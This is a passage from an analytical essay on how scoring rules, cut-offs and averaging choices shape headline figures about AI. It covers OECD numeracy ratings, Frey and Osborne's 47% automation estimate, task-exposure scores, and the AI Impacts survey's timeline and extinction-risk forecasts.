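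Another possible explanation, according to the OECD, is that experts overestimated AI in 2016 because they had little evidence, as few researchers had applied large language models to maths. Three or more experts gave uncertain answers on about half of the numeracy questions that year, compared with 18% of the questions in 2021. Those who took a side in 2016 agreed more than those in 2021, with an average majority of 74%. More research may have made the experts more confident without increasing their agreement.

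The OECD concluded from the discussion that AI's numeracy had probably changed little between 2016 and 2021, a result that none of the calculations in the table shows.

### From 66% to "57–88% of adults"

According to the abstract on the OECD website, AI could outperform 57–88% of adults in numeracy. This wide range comes from the choice of adults to compare AI with, not from the three scoring rules.

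PIAAC sorts both adults and questions into levels. On average across OECD countries, 57% of adults are at Level 2 or below in numeracy, and 88% are at Level 3 or below. A typical Level 2 adult would answer 52% of the questions correctly, a typical Level 3 adult 74% and a typical Level 4 adult 90%. AI's three scores of 66%, 67% and 73% all fall between those of typical Level 2 and Level 3 adults.

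The same 66% can produce two headline figures, depending on how analysts match AI to a level. If AI has to reach a level's typical score, it matches Level 2, and the headline figure is 57%. If analysts assign AI to the nearest level, it matches Level 3, because all three scores are closer to that level, and the headline figure is 88%.

The OECD got its range by comparing AI and adults at each level of question difficulty. AI resembled Level 2 adults on the easier and intermediate questions and Level 3 adults on the harder ones. Even Level 2 overstates AI's performance on the easiest questions, where it scored 67% and a typical Level 2 adult would score 89%. The match with Level 3 adults is partly due to AI passing two of the five hardest questions that had a verdict. Under the weighted rule, it passed one of four.

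"Outperform" is also too strong for the upper figure of 88%, which includes the 31% of adults at Level 3. A typical adult at that level would score higher than AI under all three rules.

The policy conclusions depended on the choice of level. The OECD estimated that AI could affect the numeracy tasks of 27% of workers if it matched Level 2, or 44% if it matched Level 3. Using only one group's ratings would have mattered even more. The pessimists' score would have put AI far below the average adult, who answers 57% of the questions correctly, and the optimists' score would have put it above Level 4.

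### The forecast for 2026

The experts also predicted how AI would do in 2026. The original eleven answered question by question, and by majority they predicted that AI would solve every question in both tests. The four specialists each gave a single answer for the numeracy test, and the result was also 100%.

The pilot asked only three people for a 2026 forecast: Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser, who happened to be the three most sceptical members of the 2016 panel on numeracy. By majority, they expected AI to solve 86% of the Level 3 questions and 40% of the hardest ones in 2026. The full 2016 panel had given AI 75% on the hardest questions with the technology of the day. The 2026 forecast was lower because the three members had a lower opinion of AI from the start, not because they expected it to get worse.

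The literacy forecast looks sound because GPT-4 had already beaten university students on difficult reading passages. Numeracy is harder to check, because there seems to be no published run of a current model on the 56 questions. The nearest evidence is from a different test, the ORCA benchmark, which tested five chatbots on 500 practical calculation problems in October 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with 63%, followed by xAI's Grok-4 with 62.8%, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 52%.

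The 63% figure from ORCA understates what AI can do in late 2026, because developers have since replaced all five models. ORCA also includes topics such as physics and finance, and the chatbots had none of the preparation that the OECD's instructions allowed. The experts' forecast of 100% was probably right, or close to it, for a system that a team had prepared for the OECD's numeracy test.

The optimists were therefore closer to right about how soon AI would be able to do this. Even the dated ORCA score is much closer to their 96% or more than to the pessimists' 5% or less, though it comes from a different set of problems. The pessimists were arguably closer to right about how it would happen. Developers trained general models on text and images together, rather than building a separate program for each type of question, which is close to the design that some of the low raters had described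 in 2021.

### Levels instead of votes

After these studies, the OECD stopped relying mainly on experts' ratings of test questions. Baret and colleagues give several reasons, including the cost of recruiting busy specialists every few years. The experts also kept citing direct tests of AI systems to justify their ratings, so it made sense for the OECD to use those tests too.

In 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine five-level scales with no separate scale for numeracy. Six cover mental and social abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (including reflection on one's own thinking), and a combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover vision, the handling of objects and the intelligence of robots. On each scale, Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and Level 5 covers everything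 that people can do in that area.

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The scales are based on evidence such as benchmark tests and competitions, with expert judgement used where there are gaps. Researchers have tested language and vision for decades, but there are few formal tests of social interaction and creativity.

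AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. Under this threshold rule, AI that can do most of what Level 3 describes, but not reliably, stays at Level 2. The rating also describes the state of the art across the field, so one system need not have every ability up to that level. These rules settle part of the disagreement that divided the numeracy panel, because the experts no longer have to guess what a hypothetical team could build in a year. They still have to judge which level a test result belongs to and how reliable the performance must be.

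The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the same level can mean different things on different scales. The indicators are a trial version, and the first ratings describe AI as of November 2024. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, along with a monthly survey of AI experts modelled on the Chicago panel of economists. Such a survey brings back the choices about weights and missing answers that the indicators had partly avoided.

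The cut-offs between levels matter in practice. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, current systems are unlikely to affect jobs that require Level 4 abilities, such as working in unknown environments. The OECD (2026) has since mapped the scales onto occupations to estimate each one's exposure to AI.

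## Occupations at risk of automation: uncertain cases and cut-offs

The best-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take over, which predates all of the OECD's ratings, comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). It put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt sure about. A statistical model extended these judgements to 702 occupations, which covered 138 million jobs. They then counted every worker in an occupation as "high risk" if the model gave that occupation a probability of computerisation of at least 0.7.

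The OECD collected uncertain answers and then had to decide how to score them. Frey and Osborne avoided that problem by leaving doubtful occupations unlabelled and using their model to predict the labels.

### Seventy clear cases

For each occupation, the group read the job description and task list in O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, assuming enough data was available. An occupation got a 1 only if machines could do all of its tasks, so one in which they could do nine tasks out of ten got the same 0 as one in which they could do none. The group gave 37 occupations a 1 and 33 a 0. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, note that Frey and Osborne do not explain how they combined the group's opinions into a single label for each occupation.

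The model used nine O\*NET scores for each occupation, covering dexterity and cramped workspaces, originality and artistic skill, and social skills such as negotiation. It gave an unlabelled occupation a high probability if its scores resembled those of occupations labelled 1. If the occupation was unlike any of the 70 labelled occupations, the probability moved towards 50%. A probability near 50% indicates uncertainty, but a cut-off of 0.7 counts the occupation as not high risk.

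Leaving out the doubtful occupations removed the cases that could have shown where the boundary between automatable and safe jobs lies. Suppose a single score from 0 to 10 measured how much social skill a job needs, and researchers labelled only jobs below 3, all automatable, and jobs above 7, all safe. Those labels would fit a boundary at 4 as well as one at 6. The model's assumptions about how smoothly the probability of automation changes with the score would determine where it places the boundary. If most people work in jobs between 3 and 7, those assumptions would also largely determine the headline estimate of how many workers are at risk.

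Frey and Osborne's model gave most occupations a high or low probability of automation, although the researchers had labelled only a tenth of all the occupations. Only 19% of employment was in occupations with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Frey and Osborne took this gap in the middle as a sign that automation would come in two waves with a slowdown between them. Coelli and Borland think the gap is much more likely to be an artefact of the type of model and the nearly even split between 1s and 0s in the labels.

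The labels for the clear cases also differed sharply by type of job. All nine routine office and sales jobs on the list, such as cashier and file clerk, were labelled 1 (automatable), as were ten of the eleven routine manual jobs (plumbers were the exception). Managerial, professional and technical jobs made up 24 of the 33 jobs labelled 0. From these labels, the model put 81% of employment in routine office and sales work at high risk, compared with 12% in managerial, professional and technical work. Frey and Osborne believed that machines would struggle with dexterity, but their labels showed no clear link with how much dexterity a job needs, and the model gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need more.

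To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. It ranked an automatable job above a safe one about 89% of the time, and they concluded that small changes to the list of labelled occupations would make little difference. But the test used only clear cases, which are the easiest to sort, so it is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on the other 632 occupations.

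Frey and Osborne allowed for mistakes in their labels, so the model's score for an occupation sometimes contradicted its label. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, points to waiters, whom the researchers had confidently labelled as safe but the model scored at 94%. The 47% therefore includes every American waiter. Judicial law clerks were labelled 1, meaning automatable, but scored 41%. Accuracy figures for the model in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2018), imply nine such reversals among the 70 labelled occupations.

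### Moving the cut-off

Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of workers at high risk under different cut-offs. They also fitted two other models to the same 70 labels, a simple one that uses the nine scores directly and a more flexible one that also uses their squares and combinations.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's model | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 58% | 57% |
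| 0.6 | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 49% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 31% | 47% |

With a cut-off of 0.7, Coelli and Borland put 48% of jobs at high risk of automation, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%, probably because Coelli and Borland counted only employees. Frey and Osborne give no reason for choosing 0.7, and lowering it to 0.65 would have added almost five percentage points, or more than six million workers. The flexible model's result hardly changes with the cut-off because the model gives nearly every occupation a probability close to 0 or 1. These extreme probabilities come from fitting a complicated formula to 70 data points and don't show that the predictions are certain.

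An analyst could instead drop the cut-off and average the occupations' probabilities, weighted by number of workers. The shares above each cut-off are enough to show that this average lies between about 53% and 67%. The threshold rule thus produced a lower headline figure than the model's average probability, even though it counted a 70% chance as a certainty.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2017) produced a much lower estimate, with only 9% of US jobs at risk. They argued that people in the same occupation do different tasks, and they used workers' own reports of what they do from PIAAC, the survey behind the OECD's reading and maths ratings. Coelli and Borland instead attribute most of the gap to the PIAAC data sorting workers into only 39 broad groups, which hides differences between the occupations in each group. If a group contains two occupations of equal size, one with a 95% probability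 of automation and the other with 5%, their average is 50%. A 70% cut-off counts half of these workers as at risk when the occupations are separate and none of them when they are merged.

Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 11% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Frey and Osborne's full set of probabilities was more clearly linked to job growth, but it added almost nothing to the explanation once Coelli and Borland allowed for how routine the work was. The model classified personal care aides as high-risk, but their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million. These results reflect poorly on the estimates, though Frey and Osborne had said they were estimating which jobs machines could do and were not trying to predict how many would disappear.

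### The same occupations, other judges

In early 2017 Walsh asked AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts which of the 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation within two decades. Most of the experts had published papers at leading conferences. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news website, who followed a link in an article about a poker-playing program.

| Group | People | Median number at risk | Share of the 70 |
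|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29 | 41% |
| AI experts | 200 | 33 | 47% |
| Non-experts | 473 | 37 | 53% |

The non-experts' median matches Frey and Osborne's count of 37 occupations, although they may not have picked the same ones. Both expert groups chose fewer, and the difference between the two expert groups could be due to chance. Walsh's question was also looser than the original, which required machines to be able to do every task.

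Walsh did not refit the model, so his survey does not provide a new estimate to replace the 47%. If that figure fell in proportion to the number of occupations labelled automatable, it would drop to about 42% with the AI experts' median and 37% with the robotics experts'. These figures are rough because the result depends on which labels change. Relabelling cashiers as safe, for example, would affect far more workers than relabelling technical writers.

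An occupation's label can depend on whose answers are used. Frey and Osborne labelled technical writers 1, meaning at risk of automation. In Walsh's survey, 54% of non-experts and 31% of experts agreed, so a majority vote would keep the label among non-experts but reverse it among experts. The two groups differed most on economists, whom 39% of non-experts and 12% of experts considered at risk.

Individuals within each group differed more than the groups differed from each other. The AI experts chose 31 occupations on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so experts one standard deviation below and above the average chose about 20 and 42. A small workshop could easily have chosen any number in that range.

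### Half a point for extra software

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, rated tasks instead of whole occupations. They asked whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Raters sorted tasks into three categories: the model could do this alone, could do it only with extra software that someone would have to build, or could not do it. Human raters labelled some of O\*NET's 19,265 tasks directly and covered the rest through broader work activities, and GPT-4 rated all of them separately.

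Eloundou and colleagues scored a task 1 if the model could speed it up on its own and 0 if the model could not speed it up at all. They scored the tasks in between in three ways.

| Score for tasks that need extra software | Tasks exposed, human ratings | Tasks exposed, GPT-4 ratings | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 35% | 19% |
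| 1 | 47% | 56% | 49% |

The widely quoted result, that 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected and 19% at least half, uses the middle row. From the top row to the bottom row, the average share of exposed tasks in the human ratings triples, but the share of workers above the 50% cut-off rises sixteenfold. For example, if a language model could speed up two of a job's ten equally important tasks on its own and five more only with extra software, the job would score 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether those five tasks count for zero, half or full. It would pass the 10% cut-off under all three scorings but the 50% cut-off only under the last.

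"At least 10% of their tasks" also describes the middle row loosely. A job reaches 10% there if the model can speed up a fifth of its tasks only with extra software and cannot speed up the rest.

Human raters and GPT-4 mostly agreed on which tasks a language model could speed up with or without extra software, but agreed much less on which ones it could speed up alone. Their labels for the model alone matched on 81% of tasks, compared with roughly 75% if each had picked about 15% of tasks at random. The half point therefore depends on a distinction that the raters could barely make consistently.

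This half has a different meaning from the OECD's, which counted an expert's Maybe as half a Yes. A Maybe expressed doubt, which more evidence should resolve into a Yes or a No. Here, a rater who chose the middle category judged that the software was possible, and the half stood for the investment needed to build it. The right score for such a task therefore rises over time, reaching a full Yes once someone has built the software. Eloundou and colleagues also published results with the middle category scored as 0 and as 1, which shows how much the half matters.

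### What people used AI for by 2026

The task ratings date from early 2023. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared them with its usage records. Tasks with a score of 1 accounted for 68% of Claude use, tasks with a score of 0.5 for 29%, and tasks with a score of 0 for 3%. Human raters had given about 15% of tasks a score of 1 and 32% a score of 0.5, so a task scored 0.5 got on average about a fifth as much use as a task scored 1. With GPT-4's ratings, it got about a seventh as much.

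The ratings sorted the tasks well, but the half-point scoring overestimated use so far, which was closer to the lowest scoring. In computer and mathematical jobs, the half-point scoring gives an exposure of 94%, while Claude covered 33% of tasks. Anthropic's own measure also uses a half weight, giving full weight to tasks that Claude does automatically and half weight to tasks where it assists a person.

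Usage records are also biased, because a chat log rarely shows the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, instead asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which tasks they used AI for. Several published exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores suggested, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. In most occupations where people used AI, fewer than half of workers did.

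None of this is an upper limit on what AI can do. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. The share of their work that they said AI could do entirely on its own was higher than the share in Anthropic's usage records but lower than the theoretical score. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents were regular users, many of them programmers, so the typical worker might give a lower figure.

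Actual AI use also contradicted Frey and Osborne's ranking. They expected computers to replace mainly low-wage, low-skill work and put most management, business and finance jobs at low risk. Bick and colleagues found the highest use in management and professional occupations, and Anthropic found that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure. Frey and Osborne were predicting full automation rather than heavy use of a tool, but their 70 labels did little to predict where AI would be used first.

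Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without separating tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. Anthropic's March analysis found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed US workers since late 2022. It also found that 22- to 25-year-olds were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, but this drop was barely statistically significant and did not appear among older workers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but less hiring.

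## When AI will match human workers: averages and medians of researchers' forecasts

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts, asks researchers for dates, which Frey and Osborne's group left vague when judging which jobs machines could do. For the survey's largest published wave, in October 2023, the organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people answered, about 15% of those contacted.

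*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) pooled researchers' forecasts and reported a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It reported a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. Adamczewski reanalysed the same answers, merging the two questions and taking the median of the probabilities instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Merging the questions accounts for most of the change in the 50% date, while using the median mainly moved the 20% and 80% dates.

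### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues call the first milestone "high-level machine intelligence" and the second "full automation of labor". For both, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. They assigned the questions at random and received 1,714 usable answers on tasks and 774 on occupations.

Each question also came in two versions. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half saw three periods and gave a probability for each. The periods were 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations but 10, 20 and 40 years for tasks, because the organisers kept a mistake from an earlier wave so that they could compare the waves. In both versions, each person gave three pairs of a number of years and a probability.

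Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their data cleaning in the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025. They dropped about 8% of the 17,793 answers about timing, mostly because the answers were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time. Falling probabilities are inconsistent because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. They kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years.

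Three points don't show what a person thinks about the years in between, so the analysts fitted a cumulative distribution function (CDF) to each person's answers. This curve gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves with two adjustable settings, and chose the settings that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three probabilities.

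A gamma curve has two parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. The median answers to the tasks question were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years, which is close enough to 50. Other fits were much worse, such as one that gave a 99.98% chance within 150 years when the respondent had said 90%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits in more than 15% of cases, typically because the curve matched two points and missed the third.

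Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and separately tried a different way of measuring the error. Neither change affected the pooled forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Once each researcher has a curve, analysts can combine either the probabilities that the curves give for a chosen year or the years in which the curves reach a chosen probability.

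Suppose three researchers' curves give a 90%, 40% and 5% chance that AI will match human workers by 2050, and reach 50% in 2035, 2055 and 2200. The mean probability for 2050 is 45%, so the averaged curve should reach 50% soon afterwards. The mean of the three years is 2097. The answer of 2200 moves the mean year by decades, but the same researcher's probability for 2050 has a limited effect on the mean probability because it can't go below zero.

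Among respondents asked to name a year, the average time until a 90% chance of automating all tasks was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. Almost all of that average came from four people who answered "never", which was entered as 100 million years. Averaged over the roughly 875 respondents to this version, those four answers contribute about 457,000 years. For automating all occupations, the average times to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were about 508,000, 784,000 and 1,010,000 years.

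These averages depend on an arbitrary choice, since entering "never" as 200 million years instead of 100 million would roughly double them. Grace and colleagues say the number made no difference to their own results. A curve that reaches 50% after 100 million years and one that reaches it after 200 million both give a probability of practically zero for this century, so the mean of the probabilities hardly changes.

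The median gives the same result whether it is taken over probabilities or over dates. In the example, the median probability for 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% in 2055, which is also the median 50% date. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not proved it. The proof is short for an odd number of people whose curves always rise. A person's curve has reached 50% by a given year exactly when that person's 50% date is no later than that year, so most of the curves have reached 50% by that year exactly when most of the dates are no later than it.

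### Separating the median from the merger

Adamczewski's table gives these dates for the three main versions:

| Question and rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's code, rewritten from scratch, gives a 50% date for occupations of 2110, compared with 2116 in the original paper, although the method is nominally the same.

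The last row both merges the two questions and replaces the mean. A fourth row that merged the questions but kept the mean would separate the two effects, and the published figures are enough to estimate it roughly. If both questions get equal weight, the merged mean curve lies halfway between the two separate curves. In 2037 the occupations curve is at 10% and the tasks curve is a little above 30%, so the merged mean reaches 20% in the mid-2030s. In 2110 the curves are at 50% and 80%, so the merged mean is only at 65% and reaches 80% some time later.

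Switching to the median moved the 20% date about a decade later, to 2048, and brought the 80% date forward from some time after 2110 to 2103. It had much less effect on the 50% date, which Adamczewski reports is very similar under both methods when each question is taken separately. The move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from adding the answers about occupations.

To merge the forecasts, Adamczewski resampled the occupations answers so that both questions counted equally. More people answered the tasks question, so counting every answer once would have given it more than twice the weight of the occupations question and made the merged date earlier.

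### Why the mean starts ahead and falls behind

The mean gives a higher probability than the median for early years and a lower one for late years. Adamczewski found this pattern for tasks, occupations and all four individual jobs in the survey (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher).

The early part shows up in the raw answers of people who had to give probabilities.

| Forecast | Median answer | Mean answer |
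|---|---|---|
| All tasks within 10 years | 10% | 18% |
| All tasks within 20 years | 30% | 35% |
| All tasks within 40 years | 50% | 55% |
| All occupations within 10 years | 0% | 6% |
| All occupations within 20 years | 2% | 12% |
| All occupations within 50 years | 10% | 25% |

For a year in the near future, most people give a low probability and a minority give a high one, which raises the mean but not the median. For a distant year, most people are nearly certain that the event will have happened and a minority still doubt it, so the mean falls below the median. With answers of 20%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%, for example, the median is 95% and the mean is about 75%.

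In the occupations forecasts, a large majority of researchers give very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060. For 2080 and 2100, the forecasts form one cluster near zero and another near one. By 2200 the median is above the mean. For 2500, a majority are close to certain but a substantial minority are not, and because of that minority the mean does not reach 80% until 2843.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

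The geometric mean of odds has performed well on short-run questions, but it fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did here. At least half of the people who gave a probability for automating all occupations within ten years said exactly 0%. When the question gave fixed years, more than a quarter said it was certain that machines could do a retail salesperson's job within 50 years.

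Computer rounding makes this worse. Software can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but it rounds one minus that number to exactly 1. A fitted curve that is extremely close to certainty can therefore reach exactly 100%, while an equally extreme low value stays above zero, which gives high forecasts an unfair advantage.

Raising very low answers to a floor and lowering very high ones to a matching ceiling avoids these problems, though the result depends on the floor. Adamczewski found that, on both the tasks and the occupations questions, the ordinary mean of probabilities roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%. In effect, an answer of 0.1% affects the ordinary mean much as an answer of 10% would.

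Adamczewski considers that quite extreme, since half of the survey asked people for the years in which they would put the chance at 10% and 90%. It would be odd to ask for those numbers and then distrust anything beyond them.

Some very confident answers probably deserve distrust, but part of the overconfidence may come from the curves fitted to the answers. In the online discussion of *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post about the reanalysis, one commenter objected that at least a quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2103 at 100%, and doubted that such people were experts. The 100% came from the fitted curves, the upper quarter of which had reached it by then. Nobody in the survey had to answer for 2103.

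### Choosing between the mean and the median

Adamczewski prefers the median because it gives the same answer whether the analyst pools probabilities or years. The median is also the only method of pooling years that worked on this data. Adamczewski still calls the mean reasonable, and has "very low" confidence that switching from the mean to the median is an improvement, while rating the numerical effect of the switch as high.

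The median also produces a narrower forecast, with 55 years between its 20% and 80% dates, compared with 79 years for the mean on tasks alone. Ranjan and Gneiting proved that averages of calibrated forecasts are too close to 50%, so some narrowing could be an improvement. That argument depends on each expert knowing something the others don't. The median narrows the forecast whether or not that is true, because it doesn't depend on how far the most extreme forecasts are from the middle.

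The mean is easier to defend when opinion has split into two camps. The median can then jump from one camp's answer to the other's if a couple of people change their minds, much as single votes decided the OECD's numeracy verdicts, while the mean barely moves. The occupations answers for 2080 and 2100 are split in roughly this way. The mean summarizes them better for a reader who thinks one camp is right but cannot tell which.

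The mean has its own drawback, because a fairly small group of firm sceptics can push its late dates back by centuries. It seems preferable for estimating how soon this might happen, since it keeps the views of people who expect it early. But as the year by which it will probably have happened, the mean's 2843 reflects the sceptics' views more than those of the panel as a whole.

A single curve, whether average or median, hides most of the disagreement among researchers. The narrow band around the average in Grace and colleagues' chart shows only how precisely a large sample estimates that average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, according to Adamczewski, who recommends showing the middle half of respondents instead. That half gave chances from 1% to 60% that AI will match human workers by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

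### The wording moved the date more than the formula did

People asked to name years gave earlier forecasts than people asked to name probabilities. The pooled 50% date for all tasks was 2040 in the first group, 17 years away, and 2057 in the second, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which question format gives more accurate forecasts, so they gave both equal weight, which produced the published date of 2047.

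The raw answers show the same gap. The median respondent in one group, asked when the chance would reach 50%, said in 20 years. The median respondent in the other group, asked for the chance within 20 years, said 30%. For retail salespeople, the median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% chose 2043 or earlier.

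The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering them. It's also hard to justify logically, because a job consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do all or nearly all jobs.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the difference between answers to the tasks and occupations questions, without choosing one. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed a series of questions about specific jobs, and thinking about a job such as a surgeon's may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or imagined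 employers having to adopt the technology, despite instructions to ignore adoption.

The separate forecasts conflict in another way. The pooled 50% date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 2050, three years after the date for doing every task. The dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were also later than 2047. A machine that could do every task could do these too, so none of these dates should be later. Different random groups answered the different questions, so the pooled dates can conflict even if each person's forecasts were consistent.

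The survey also produced a rough third estimate. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it, and the analysts calculated how long the rest would take at the same pace. The median was 19 years to human level, much closer to the tasks date than to the occupations date. Most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, which this method doesn't account for. The estimate is weak support for the earlier date, because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before machines could do everything.

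Adamczewski treats the tasks and occupations questions as two wordings of one question and merges the forecasts, partly because readers will remember only one number. This is reasonable if the definitions are taken literally. But if many respondents took the occupations question to be about adoption, the merged forecast combines two different events, much as the OECD's 66% combined ratings of two different imagined machines. Adamczewski also concedes that expert opinion may be unstable rather than divided.

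The make-up of the panel affected the forecasts less than the wording of the questions did. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than the others. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part, so correcting for that would make the forecast date slightly earlier.

### The date that readers remember

Adamczewski looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's citations of the 2024 paper. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the tasks date and one gave both. This is a small sample, but later coverage has followed the same pattern. In October 2025, when the survey answers were two years old, the trade publication PYMNTS announced them under the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

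Sarma and colleagues give both dates in their 2026 review, but they put 2047 first and say that the later date, 2116, requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have understood the question that way, but they were instructed to ignore adoption. Without that explanation, readers would wonder why the same survey produced dates 69 years apart.

The size of the recent change also depends on which date is used. The 50% date for tasks hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 waves, from 2061 to 2060, and then fell by 13 years to 2047 in the 2023 wave. The date for occupations went from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate 2019 survey, which resurveyed people from the 2016 wave, found their date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The drop in 2023 doesn't seem to come from the larger panel, because authors from the two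 conferences in the earlier waves and those from the four new venues had dates for all tasks within about three months of each other.

### What has happened since

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its *FAQ* said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by May 2026. The October 2023 answers are therefore still the latest published from this survey, though other groups have polled experts on AI timelines more recently, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

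Some of the survey's narrower forecasts can now be checked. The organisers asked about 39 tasks, with around 250 people answering on each, and again averaged their probabilities.

| Milestone | Pooled 50% date in the 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code from a description and examples | About 2025 | Arguably possible by 2023, certainly by 2024 |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | By 2028 | Within reach of AI agents by 2026 |
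| Download and fine-tune an open language model unaided | By 2028 | Within reach of AI agents by 2026 |

The Python forecast was about 2027 in the 2022 wave. Researchers later moved it earlier, but it was still too late. The two software forecasts look roughly right or slightly late.

When milestones arrive early, the mean scores better than the median because it gives more probability to early dates. Adamczewski did not chart the individual tasks, but the mean probably gives more probability to early dates for them too. The advantage can be small. If the mean gave a 5% chance to something that then happened and the median gave 1%, their Brier scores would be 0.90 and 0.98. Three milestones are also a poor sample, since successes attract attention sooner than failures. A proper test would score both rules on all 39 tasks, including physical ones such as wiring a new house, which the researchers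 did not expect AI to do until 2040.

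## Extinction risk: the share of researchers above 10%

The researchers who gave AI Impacts the dates 2047 and 2116 also estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Their 1,321 answers have a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%, and nearly half are 10% or more. All three figures became headlines, and each is an accurate summary of the answers. The last one comes from a threshold rule with a cut-off at 10%.

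Journalists and campaigners have used the median, the mean and the share. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5% median an "average estimate", although the mean was three times as high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, uses a mean of 14.4% from a slightly different question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, uses a share of 38%.

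### Four wordings

Grace and colleagues asked almost all respondents to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three direct questions, picked at random. The broadest was how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another limited this to the next 100 years, and the third covered the same outcome if caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

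| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

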